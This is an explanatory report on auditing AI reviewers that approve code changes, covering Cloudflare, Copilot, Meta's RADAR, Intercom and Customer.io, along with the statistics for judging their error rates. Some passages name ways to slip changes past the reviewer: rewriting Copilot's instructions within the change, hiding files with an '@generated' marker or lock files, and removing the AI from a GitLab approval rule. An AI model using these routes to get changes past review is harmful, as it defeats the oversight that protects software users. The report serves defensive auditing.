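# Auditing AI Reviewers That Approve Software Changes

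## What an AI reviewer decides and what an audit examines

In code review, someone other than the author examines a software change before it joins the shared codebase. An AI reviewer uses a language model to read the proposed change and report findings, a decision, or both. During 2026, several companies began letting such systems approve some changes with no human reviewer. In September, the code-hosting company GitHub announced a preview of this feature for customers of its AI assistant, Copilot (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). In November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), a change can reach the main codebase with no human involvement under a suitable policy. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream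 with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, has a similar arrangement modelled on RADAR, Meta's system for automatically merging low-risk changes.

Teams are under pressure to let AI reviewers approve changes because there are too many for people to read line by line. Anthropic's shared repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company's Claude Code team.

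An audit of an AI reviewer examines how often its decisions are wrong and what could stop a wrong decision from affecting the software's users. Both depend on more than the model, so an auditor also has to understand the system around it.

### From pull request to release

A developer or coding agent works on a separate copy of the code called a branch. When the change is ready, the author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch to the main version (GitLab calls it a merge request). Automated tests then build the software and check that it still works. Reviewers read the diff, the list of lines the change adds and removes. Once the pull request has the approvals the project requires, a person or an automatic rule merges it.

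Merged code doesn't reach users until it is deployed, and careful companies deploy in stages. In May 2026, Cloudflare, which runs a global network in front of its customers' websites, explained how it updates Workers, its service for running customers' code. Each update goes out in waves, starting with customers on the free plan, while software monitors the traffic. If the update breaks something, the system rolls back to the previous version before most customers notice.

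According to @IT, changes to Anthropic's own coding tool go through nine stages, including tests, an AI code review, a separate AI security review, approval by zero to two people depending on risk, a second run of all checks against the latest main version, a trial among employees, and a staged public release. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents.

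The later stages protect against some defects much better than others. Monitoring detects a change that crashes servers, but a missing permission check causes no crash, and the page loads normally for a user who shouldn't have access to it. Review may well be the last stage with a real chance of catching security defects that cause no visible failure.

### One merge request at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the company's internal reviewer in enough detail to follow a change through it. Suppose an engineer changes 60 lines in four files, one of them in a folder named "auth", and opens a merge request.

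A job starts and fetches the current settings, including which model each agent should use. A filter removes from the diff what Cloudflare regards as noise, such as compressed files and most machine-generated code. A short program then sorts the request by size. A change of ten lines or fewer gets two agents, one of up to 100 lines gets four, and a larger one gets the full set. A 60-line change would normally get four, but a change with a file path that looks security-related always gets the full set.

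Cloudflare now runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers in parallel. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with Cloudflare's engineering standards, and the upkeep of the instruction files that coding agents read. Each reviewer can open other source files and search the codebase, and it grades its findings as critical (exploitable, or certain to cause an outage), warning (a concrete risk or measurable regression) or suggestion. Cloudflare instructs the security reviewer not to report theoretical risks or problems in code that the change does not touch.

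A coordinator, running on a stronger model, collects the findings. It merges duplicates, drops those it judges speculative or false, opens the source code when unsure, and settles how severe the rest are. A fixed rubric turns the result into a decision:

| What is left after the coordinator's pass | Decision | Effect in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or trivial suggestions | Approved | The bot approves |
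| Suggestions only | Approved with comments | The bot approves |
| Some warnings, no risk to production | Approved with comments | The bot approves |
| Several warnings that form a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The bot withdraws any earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | The bot requests changes and blocks the merge |

Suppose the security reviewer finds that a new function skips the login check, and the coordinator agrees. The bot blocks the merge, the engineer pushes a correction, and the system reviews the merge request again with access to its earlier findings. Repeat reviews are common. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system made 131,246 review runs on 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 per request. The median run took 3 minutes 39 seconds.

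### Comment, verdict, approval, merge

"The AI approved it" can describe several events. A comment is a remark on the code, which the author may ignore. A verdict is the reviewer's decision to approve the whole change, block it or send it to a human. An approval is a recorded decision that the change may proceed, and it matters only if it counts under the project's rules. Merging puts the change into the main codebase.

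GitHub separates Copilot's assessment of a change from its approval. Every Copilot review contains comments and an "approval assessment", which GitHub says does not by itself count towards the conditions for merging. An administrator can enable real approvals for the whole repository or for chosen file paths, and Copilot's approval then satisfies the rule on required approvals just as a teammate's would. Among human reviewers, only those with write or admin permission can meet a repository's review requirement, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

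Other products give the reviewer different powers. GitLab's security reviewer requests changes when it finds a problem of critical or high severity and comments on less severe ones, but it never approves a change, even when it finds nothing (GitLab, 2026). Claude Approvals, part of Anthropic's Claude Ship, can approve changes, though Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode, as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports. If the team has also turned on GitHub's automatic merging, a change merges almost as soon as it is approved.

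Cloudflare's bot records an approval in GitLab, but Cloudflare does not state whether projects count it towards their required approvals. An auditor would settle this first. If the approval counts, a vulnerability the bot misses can be merged without a person's approval. Otherwise, a person must still approve the change, and the concern is whether they read the code or rely on the bot's approval.

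### False approvals and false blocks

An AI reviewer makes a false approval when it approves a change containing a defect that the review is meant to stop, and a false block when it blocks a change with no such defect.

False approvals and false blocks harm different people. A false approval harms users, through an outage or stolen data, and the engineers who repair the damage, often weeks later and without knowing which change caused it. A false block immediately burdens the developer who wrote the change with delay and argument. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows the difference in scale. A program crashed on a data file it could not handle because its code assumed that inputs would always be valid. Cloudflare argues that if it had enforced its present rules earlier, the result would have been a rejected merge request that took up one developer's time, instead of millions of failed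 requests. The company believes the AI reviewer would have spotted the line in question, but nobody can now test whether it would have done so that day.

An AI reviewer should not necessarily block a change whenever it is in doubt. A false block can delay an urgent security fix, and developers who encounter enough false blocks stop reading the findings or look for a way around the reviewer. Cloudflare's rubric explicitly favors approval, so a single warning does not block an otherwise clean change.

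Both definitions also depend on what the review is meant to stop, which each company decides for itself. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, explains that the company's standards contain SHOULD and MUST requirements, and that violating even a MUST doesn't block approval until the standard containing it has the status "enforced". The reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 violations, of which almost 16,000, about 7%, led it to withhold approval. It let the other 93% pass by design, so an auditor who counted those as false approvals would be measuring the company's rules rather than the reviewer's errors.

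The number of overrides is a poor measure of how many blocks were false. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can type "break glass" to force an approval, and Cloudflare is proud that this happened only 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of merge requests. But most merge requests were probably never blocked, so the relevant figure is the share of blocked requests that were overridden, and Cloudflare does not publish how many it blocked. Some of the 288 overrides may have been for urgent hotfixes rather than to correct a wrong verdict. The count also misses cases where an engineer rewrites sound code to satisfy the bot.

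### What an audit covers

An audit first examines the reviewer's model and version, which can change from one review to the next. When a model is overloaded, Cloudflare's system switches to the previous generation, and staff can redirect every running job to another provider within about five seconds. The system also uses a cheaper coordinator model for small changes. An error rate measured on one model may not hold for its substitute, so the auditor needs a log of which model produced each verdict.

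The model works from instructions, which can change or go missing. If Cloudflare's system fails to fetch a template at the start of a job, the review continues without it. Copilot used to take its review instructions from the main version of the code, but in July GitHub (2026) switched to the branch that contains the proposed change, so that teams could test new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore use the same pull request to rewrite the instructions Copilot will follow when reviewing it. This mattered little while Copilot could only comment, but it matters a good deal in a repository that counts Copilot's approvals, unless the administrator has prevented Copilot from approving changes to the instruction files.

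An AI reviewer may not see all the code that changed. Cloudflare's filter removes lock files, which record the exact version of each outside package that a program uses. Changing a few lines in such a file can be enough to replace a sound package with a malicious one, and the agents would not see those lines in the diff they receive. The filter also removes files with a marker such as "@generated" in their opening lines, except database migrations. Based on that description, an author could hide an ordinary file from review by adding one comment at the top. Cloudflare may well have other scanners that close both gaps, and an auditor would ask to see them.

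Permissions determine how much damage a misled reviewer can do. An auditor lists what the reviewer's account may read, run, approve and merge, and what it can reach over the network. GitHub put Copilot's reviews behind a firewall by default in July, but the firewall does not work on machines that customers host themselves, so reviews there run without it. Claude Ship divides its powers among agents. The Tech Portal describes one that finds problems, another that fixes them and cannot approve, and a third that approves.

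An audit next examines the ordinary program that turns findings into a decision. At Cloudflare, this means the sorting of changes by size and the rubric, either of which can produce a false approval even when every model works as intended. A ten-line change goes to one general reviewer instead of the security specialist, unless its file path suggests it is security-related, yet ten lines are enough to create a security hole in a login system. Changes in this smallest class made up 24,529 of the month's reviews, nearly a fifth. A change with a real defect also passes under the rubric if the coordinator rates the defect as a single warning.

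Some systems add a policy file that describes which changes the AI may approve by itself. In Claude Approvals, this is a plain-language document stored in the repository. Because a model has to interpret the policy, the auditor tests the wording as well as the model. For example, "routine changes" may cover more than the writer intended.

Finally, an audit examines who can overrule the reviewer. At Cloudflare, people can do this visibly with "break glass", or less visibly by replying "won't fix" or "acknowledged" to a finding, which the system then treats as resolved. Cloudflare does not specify who may give that reply, so an auditor should use the change author's account to try it on a critical finding.

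An AI reviewer can correctly reject a change and still fail to keep it from being merged. Suppose a GitLab project requires approval from an AI reviewer that catches every serious flaw, and the reviewer refuses a change that exposes customer records. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, authors cannot approve their own merge requests by default, but they can get around this restriction by editing the approval rule on an individual request. The author removes the AI reviewer from the rule, approves the change herself and merges it. A setting that prevents such edits would have stopped her, but a test of the model alone would have found no problem with the project.

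Auditing an AI reviewer is different from reviewing the code a second time, even when it involves reading the same code. Suppose engineers re-read 300 changes that the AI reviewer approved and find security defects in four. A code review would lead to four repairs. An audit would also use these findings to estimate the share of approved changes with security defects, which is a little over 1% but very uncertain with so few cases, and to trace how each defect got through. One defect may have been in a lock file that no agent saw. Another may have been in a nine-line change that skipped the security specialist, and a third may have been found, rated a warning and approved under the rubric. If the fourth was in plain view and no agent mentioned it, it is the only one of the four that a better model might have caught, because the other three were not the model's errors.

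## What revert and incident rates show about an AI reviewer

Companies that let AI reviewers approve changes usually defend the practice by citing their rates of reverts (merged changes that engineers later undo) and production incidents (failures in the running service). Most companies already count both, so the figures take little work to collect, and they describe real changes rather than test cases. The published rates are low, but it is much harder to tell how far the AI reviewer is responsible for them.

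### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta built RADAR to relieve its human reviewers. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR as a series of filters, only one of which is a language model.

The funnel first sorts changes (Meta calls them diffs) by source. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across a large codebase. If a codemod follows fixed rules, Meta vets the program once and accepts its changes without AI review. If the codemod uses a language model, RADAR examines each change. Other changes come from RACER, a tool in which an AI agent follows standing instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production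 incidents in the past 60 days, engineers seldom rejected or reverted them, and enough of them merged to make that history meaningful. Human authors qualify by job role and must belong to an on-call rotation.

RADAR's static rules then exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and any change that requires an additional review. For human authors, they also exclude unfinished changes and changes that contain certain phrases in the code or certain kinds of file.

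Next, a machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, a human-written change passes this step only if it ranks among the safest 5% of all changes. The default cut-off is the safest 50% for changes from a trusted runbook and the safest 20% for changes from other AI sources. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own limits.

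A language model reads the code only after that. It looks for safe signals, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of dead code, and for risk signals, such as a logic error or a security vulnerability. It accepts the change if every edit falls into a safe category, no risk signal appears, and its own confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

Ordinary programs run the final checks before the merge. A change written by a bot also waits for a set period in which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes may merge at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

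By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The revert rate was one third that of changes outside RADAR, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. Adams and colleagues do not publish the underlying rates, so a reader cannot tell whether RADAR's revert rate at Meta was closer to 2% or 0.2%.

### Which changes the RADAR rates count

Only a change that the reviewer approved can be a false approval, so the natural denominator for revert and incident rates is the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged. Adams and colleagues instead divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not merge.

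The effect depends on what happened to those 203,570 changes. If their authors abandoned all of them, including them lowers RADAR's rates misleadingly, because an abandoned change cannot cause an incident. With only merged changes counted, RADAR's revert rate would be about 54% of the outside rate instead of a third, and its incident rate about one thirty-first instead of one fiftieth. If RADAR instead sent the changes to human reviewers, who approved most of them, then some of the failures in RADAR's total come from changes it declined to approve, and its real record could be better than the published one. Both probably happened, in unknown proportions.

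It is also unclear whether the totals include the codemods that skip AI review. If they do, the rates partly describe changes that no language model read. Where a colleague also reviewed a change after it merged, the colleague's objections may account for some of the reverts. An auditor at Meta could resolve these questions with a table that follows each change from source to outcome.

### Intercom and Customer.io

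Intercom, which sells customer-service software, uses a set of AI agents that each check one aspect of a pull request, such as safety or logic. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, over 19% of pull requests now go through with no human reviewer, and a pilot of more than 100 pull requests produced no reverts. The company also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, the part of the software that users see, the figures were 0.22% and 2.00%.

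Those four percentages group changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them, although Intercom goes on to treat them as evidence for its automated approvals. AI agents write over 93% of the company's pull requests, and about 19% of all its pull requests have no human reviewer. Even if agents wrote all of that 19%, roughly 74 in every 100 pull requests were written by an agent and went to a human for approval. That is about four fifths of the AI-written pull requests, assuming similar shares in the period over which Intercom counted reverts. The low revert rate for AI-written code therefore mostly reflects changes that people approved.

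The human-written group is also unusual. The company's technology chief said in a reply to readers that agents wrote 93.6% of pull requests, which leaves about one in sixteen written by people. Engineers at a company like this may write code by hand because the task is difficult or an agent has already failed at it. If so, a high revert rate for this group would not be surprising.

Customer.io, whose software sends marketing messages for other businesses, uses an AI reviewer that approves over 60% of all its pull requests and leaves architectural changes, infrastructure and breaking changes to people. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports more than 500 AI-approved pull requests over three months, with no production incidents. Bates gives no incident count for the pull requests that people approved, so the two incident rates can't be compared.

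### From a low failure rate to a reliable reviewer

The companies argue that the AI reviewer is reliable because AI-approved changes fail less often than other changes. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: that reverts and incidents track the defects a review should stop, that the two groups of changes were comparable before review, and that the reviewer caused the difference.

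Reverts track defects that people notice, but a silent defect, such as a missing permission check, may never lead to a revert. Engineers also repair many faults with a further change instead of undoing the original. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that teams may fix a regression without declaring an incident, that some reverts are only precautionary, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused a failure.

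A revert rate may be weak evidence of how well review works. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reverts, as a share of pull requests, declined slightly. The AI reviewers may have done the job as well as the people they replaced, or neither kind of review may have had much influence on reverts. The data cannot separate these explanations. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

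An auditor should also check how a study defines its revert rate before using it. He and colleagues count pull requests that undo earlier changes, not pull requests that were themselves later undone. On this measure, pull requests with the company's AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. This result concerns who writes the reverts and doesn't show that AI-written code breaks less often. The share of reverts can also fall while their number grows. In this study, revert pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of reverts fell.

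**The groups are comparable.** This is the weakest of the three assumptions, because all these systems select low-risk changes before the AI reviewer approves any. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

Adams and colleagues explain that the Diff Risk Score should catch a large share of incidents while flagging few changes, for example 60% of the incident-causing changes in the riskiest 10%. If 100,000 changes caused 100 incidents, the riskiest 10,000 would cause 60 of them, a rate of 0.6%. The other 90,000 would cause 40, a rate of about 0.044%. Even before any review, the riskiest changes would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest.

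Suppose we replace the language model with a program that approves every change it receives. If people review the risky tenth of changes and catch no defects, and the program receives the rest, the program will appear 13.5 times as safe as human review. In practice people would catch some defects, which would narrow the gap, but the program's good record would still come entirely from receiving safer changes.

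The 60% is only Meta's example of how the score should work. For measured values we have to go back to the score's early days. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several models on Meta's past changes, including a simple baseline model. Its results give smaller ratios, though still large ones:

| Riskiest share of changes | Share of severe incidents they caused | Failure rate compared with the rest |
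|---|---|---|
| 5%, baseline model | 18.7% | 4.4 times |
| 10%, baseline model | 27.9% | 3.5 times |
| 50%, baseline model | 84.6% | 5.5 times |
| 10%, RADAR paper's illustration | 60% | 13.5 times |

The safest 50% of changes matter most here, because trusted runbooks may merge anything in that range. Even with the 2024 baseline, that half failed less than a fifth as often as the other half. On these figures, selecting changes by risk score alone would not produce RADAR's one fiftieth. But the current score uses a newer model, the default cutoff for human authors is far stricter than 50%, and the score is only one of the filters.

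RADAR's rule on runbooks also selects changes by the outcome being measured. A runbook that causes an incident loses its eligibility for at least 60 days, and its later changes count towards the human-reviewed group. The rule is sensible engineering, but it leaves RADAR with the sources that have good records and moves those with bad records to the human reviewers it is compared with.

The gap between the two RADAR results fits this explanation fairly well. The incident rate fell to one-fiftieth, while the revert rate fell only to one-third. The Diff Risk Score predicts incidents, so a group chosen by that score should differ more in incidents than in reverts. But a language model good at spotting severe defects could produce the same pattern, so the gap is only weak evidence for this explanation.

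Intercom also selects which changes its system can approve automatically. *Webinar Q&A*, published under the name of Intercom's AI product, Fin, says that the system focuses on low-risk changes and that approval depends on the size of the pull request and how much damage it could do. Each repository has its own list of areas safe for automatic approval, and large pull requests always go to a person unless the author breaks them up.

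Even if AI-approved and human-approved changes were perfectly matched, comparing their revert and incident rates would not show how much the language model contributes, because AI-approved changes also pass through other safeguards. At Meta, these include static rules, a risk score and a waiting period. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, which catches faults regardless of who approved the change. Intercom's agents also refuse large pull requests, which encourages engineers to write smaller ones that Intercom says are easier to test and undo. The size limit would have this benefit even if the agents' reading of the code were worthless.

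Meta came close to a useful test of RADAR when it raised the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Changes between the two, previously too risky for RADAR, became eligible. If their failure rate stayed the same after the switch, that would be fairly good evidence that RADAR handled them about as well as the earlier process did. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not deteriorate, but they give only the rates for all 535,290 changes combined, not the rates from before the switch or for the newly eligible group. An auditor with access to the data could calculate the missing rates in an afternoon.

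The AI reviewers may still be good. A reviewer that caught every defect would have low revert and incident rates, but a mediocre one behind the same filters could have rates almost as low.

### The reply that people approved the outages

Intercom responds to critics who find AI approval reckless by saying that humans reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human approval makes a change safe. It also sets a realistic standard, since an AI reviewer can be an improvement without being perfect.

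Outages caused by human-approved changes are weak evidence about whether people or the AI review better. If people approve every change, they approve every change that causes an outage, however good they are at reviewing. Comparing the two also requires the number of human approvals that caused no outage, for the kind of change the AI now handles.

The human standard may also be low. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no written comment. Some of those approvals surely followed a careful reading, but if many did not, even a correct finding that the AI does as well as people would not be very reassuring.

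Meta offers a better version of the reply, one that considers what would have happened to the same changes under human review. According to a footnote in Adams and colleagues, experts examined all the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But the experts already knew that the changes had caused incidents, and the paper does not report how they reached their judgement or how many incidents there were. A more convincing test would give reviewers a mix of incident-causing and harmless changes without telling them which were which.

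### No failures in 500 approvals

Customer.io's result has a different problem. The true incident rate may still be above zero even though no incidents have happened yet, just as a coin that lands heads five times in a row may still be an ordinary coin. We need a way to work out how high that rate could be.

Suppose every approval has the same probability *p* of causing an incident, and that approvals are independent of one another. The probability of getting through *n* approvals with no incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, such a clean run becomes less and less likely. By convention, we look for the value of *p* at which its probability falls to 5%:

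(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* cases with no failures, is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three.

For 500 approvals with no incidents, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. The true rate may be far lower. But at a true rate of 0.2%, or one incident in 500 approvals on average, a company would have about a 37% chance of seeing none in its first 500. At Customer.io's pace of roughly 2,000 AI approvals a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean 12 incidents a year.

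Intercom's pilot gives a looser bound. It had no reverts in 100 pull requests, which puts the upper limit on the revert rate at about 3%, higher than the 2.00% the company reports for human-written frontend code. The pilot alone therefore could not show that AI-approved changes were reverted less often than that code. In the first four weeks of wider use, Intercom merged 497 pull requests that AI had both written and approved, but it gives no separate revert count for them. Smaller samples call for even more caution. The backup company Rewind had no reverts or incidents in two weeks, a result that North (2026) calls merely directional in *Review is the bottleneck now*.

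The bound is also optimistic if the assumptions behind it fail, as they probably do to some extent:

- The 500 approvals are not all alike. If only 50 of them touched login or permission code, the bound for that kind of change is 3/50, or 6%. An auditor should apply the rule separately to each kind of change that matters.
- A change approved last week has had little time to fail. It should not count the same as one that has been in use for three months.
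- The rule covers only failures that someone would have noticed. If an incident means an outage, 500 approvals without one put no limit on the rate of silent security defects.
- Companies are more likely to write about a clean start than a bad one. Among ten companies with the same mediocre reviewer, the lucky ones will publish.

A company would need 30,000 approvals without a single incident to bring the upper bound on the incident rate down to one in 10,000. Customer.io would take about 15 years to reach that number at its reported pace. Meta, where RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, could reach it within days.

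### A randomised comparison

The best way to remove the selection effect is to assign changes to AI or human review at random. A company would first apply its rules and risk score as usual to identify the changes eligible for AI approval. A program would then randomly assign each eligible change before any reviewer had seen it. With enough changes, the two groups would contain about the same mix of easy and difficult work. Both would also go through the same tests and staged release, so any lasting difference in failures would come from the review.

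A change assigned to the AI reviewer must still count in the AI group if the AI refuses it and passes it to a person. If the company compared only the approved changes, each reviewer's decisions would again determine its own sample. For the same reason, a change should stay in its assigned group even if its author insists on a human reviewer, as Intercom lets any engineer do. Pull requests for the same feature should go to the same group because they are likely to fail together. People who trace an incident to its cause should not know who approved the change.

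The company should also decide in advance how long to wait for failures, say 90 days. It should not rely on reverts alone. Security specialists could read a random sample of merged changes from both groups, without knowing which group each change came from, and record the defects they find. This would catch defects that never cause a revert, such as a missing permission check.

Trials of this kind are practical, and Meta already runs them on other questions about review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes a trial of more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%, randomly assigned to the normal process or to one with an additional recommended reviewer and a warning before merging. With the additional reviewer, 9.56% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold, and review took only 0.45% longer. Another trial, with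 over 5,000 changes, compared two methods of choosing that reviewer. These experiments added a human reviewer to risky changes. Meta, Intercom and Customer.io do not appear to have published a trial of whether a company can safely remove one from ordinary changes.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that human-approved changes in the eligible pool have a revert rate of 0.5%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice as high among AI-approved ones. By a standard calculation, it would need about 4,700 changes per group. Incidents are rarer than reverts, and if their rate were 0.05%, detecting a doubling would take about 47,000 changes per group. Meta could reach either number. A company with 2,000 eligible changes a year would need almost five years for the reverts alone, and would have replaced the model several times by then. It would learn more, and much sooner,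 from seeded defects (known flaws that testers place in sample changes), because it can make them as common as it likes.

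## Measuring wrong approvals and wrong blocks

An auditor can measure an AI reviewer's errors directly by giving it changes whose defects the auditor already knows. The test also has to include sound changes, so that it measures wrong blocks as well as wrong approvals.

### Building the test set

Past incidents supply the most realistic defects. The auditor finds the change that caused an incident and resubmits it in a copy of the repository as it stood at the time. Incident reports tend to name the change that fixed the fault, so someone has to trace the fault back to the change that introduced it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, did this on a large scale to build CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks from open-source projects and one large company. For bugs found after merging, their software looked up which pull request had last touched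 the lines that each fix altered or deleted. This method is noisy because the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it. A language model checked 1,168 of the resulting matches and kept 736. An auditor has to trace a defect by hand if its fix only added lines, such as a missing permission check, because there are no earlier lines to look up.

CRBugBench also includes bugs that human reviewers caught before merging. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of those, but only 64.2% of the bugs that were discovered after the merge. A test set drawn only from old review comments would therefore probably overstate how many bugs the reviewer catches. CRBugBench counts a bug as found if it appears among the reviewer's top five comments. An audit of approvals needs a stricter count, because a reviewer can mention a bug and still approve the change.

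A reversed security fix is quicker to prepare. The auditor undoes a past fix and submits the result as a new change, keeping the original fix as a record of what is wrong. However, the diff may show a safeguard being deleted, when the original author probably never wrote one. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the complete change that first introduced each vulnerability. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 such changes from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight current models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities.

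Seeded defects let the auditor choose what to test. An auditor who is mainly worried about missing permission checks, for example, can plant fifty of them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes 30 pull requests written for copies of ten open-source projects, 25 with planted defects and five without. Each defect had a scoring rule before its pull request was opened, and a check confirmed that the rule found the defect in the new version of the code and not in the old one. Writing the rule first stops a tester from adjusting it to fit the reviewer's answer. However, seeding covers only the mistakes a tester thinks of.

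Each defective change needs a benign control, the same change without the defect. Otherwise a reviewer that blocked everything in the "auth" folder would seem to catch every login flaw. For a seeded defect, the control is the change before the tester added the defect. For a past incident, it is the original change combined with its later repair. SecPRBench builds its controls this way and, where possible, confirms them by running an attack that must fail on the code before the change, succeed after the change, and fail again after the repair. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduced MalPR-Bench, which uses incomplete versions of real fixes as its defective changes and the complete fixes as controls.

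A control lacks one particular defect but may have others, so someone should read the reviewer's finding before counting a blocked control as a false block.

Matched pairs alone usually include too few sound changes to measure the rate of false blocks precisely. Suppose a reviewer blocks 75 of 100 defective changes and 8 of the 100 sound changes paired with them. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate could be between about 66% and 82%, and its true rate of false blocks between about 4% and 15%. Over 10,000 mostly sound changes, that could mean between about 400 and almost 1,500 false blocks. Several hundred ordinary sound changes are worth adding because they are easy to collect and would narrow this range.

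Public benchmark scores can't replace this work. The reviewers in the CRBugBench study did up to 25.5% worse on the large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs in it required knowledge of the wider project. Yang, He and colleagues advise companies to build a benchmark from their own repositories.

### Keeping the answers away from the reviewer

A reviewer with access to the repository may find the answer to a test case there. SecPRBench removes the Git history and blocks all network access except the connection to the model. CRBugBench keeps the history but deletes everything after the change under review, and its instructions to the reviewer don't mention that there is a bug. In a company, the answer may also be in an incident report stored beside the code, in a linked ticket, or in a commit message such as "undo login fix". Some reviewers, including Cloudflare's, retain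 their earlier findings on a pull request, so every test run needs a new pull request.

The reviewer's instructions are a less obvious leak. After an incident, a sensible team adds a rule telling the reviewer to look for that kind of fault, perhaps with the faulty code as an example. If the incident is then used as a test case, it measures whether the reviewer follows the new rule rather than how it handles a fault nobody warned it about.

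For this reason the auditor keeps two sets of cases. The people who write the instructions can use the practice set freely. Only the auditors see the held-out set, and they give the team only total results. All versions of the same bug belong in the same set, because practising on one version will reveal the others. When someone writes an instruction in response to a held-out case, that case moves to the practice set and a new one replaces it. Searching the instructions, examples and stored memory for function names from the held-out cases takes a few minutes and catches the more obvious leaks.

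None of this helps if the model saw the bug and its fix during training, which is a real possibility with well-known open-source vulnerabilities. Private code and recent defects are safer.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 changes

Take a company whose developers submit 10,000 changes, of which 2% are defective. Its AI reviewer blocks 75% of the defective changes and 8% of the sound ones:

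| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Sound | 784 | 9,016 | 9,800 |
| Total | 934 | 9,066 | 10,000 |

The reviewer makes 50 false approvals among 9,066 approved changes, or 0.55%. It also makes 784 false blocks among 934 blocked changes. Only 150 blocks (16%) at this company are therefore justified, even though the reviewer passes 92% of sound changes.

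Medical testing has standard names for the two rates that describe the reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of defective changes it blocks, here 0.75, and specificity is the share of sound changes it approves, here 0.92. With *b* for the base rate, the formulas that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for diagnostic tests become:

Justified share of blocks = sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

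Defective share of approvals = (1 − sensitivity) × *b* / [(1 − sensitivity) × *b* + specificity × (1 − *b*)]

Both shares depend heavily on the base rate. The next table keeps the same reviewer and varies only how many of the 10,000 changes are defective:

| Base rate | False approvals | False blocks | Defective share of approvals | Justified share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 798 | 0.05% | 2% |
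| 2% | 50 | 784 | 0.55% | 16% |
| 10% | 250 | 720 | 2.9% | 51% |
| 50% | 1,250 | 400 | 21% | 90% |

The bottom row describes a typical test set, with one control for each defective change. A vendor could truthfully report that 90% of its reviewer's blocks were justified in testing, but a customer with a 2% base rate of defective changes would find that only 16% of its own blocks were justified. An auditor should ask for sensitivity and specificity, and use them with the company's own base rate to calculate the other figures.

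The defective share of approvals can make a useless reviewer look better than a useful one. At a base rate of 0.2%, a program that approved every change would have a defective share of 0.2%, lower than the 0.55% that a useful reviewer achieves at a base rate of 2%. Selecting low-risk changes therefore lowers the defective share, just as it lowers revert rates.

### Catching more defects or raising fewer false alarms

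An AI reviewer can be set to block on slight suspicion or only on strong evidence. Here is the same company with three possible settings, using invented but plausible rates:

| Setting | Defective changes blocked | Sound changes blocked | False approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 100 | 196 |
| Middle | 75% | 8% | 50 | 784 |
| Strict | 90% | 25% | 20 | 2,450 |

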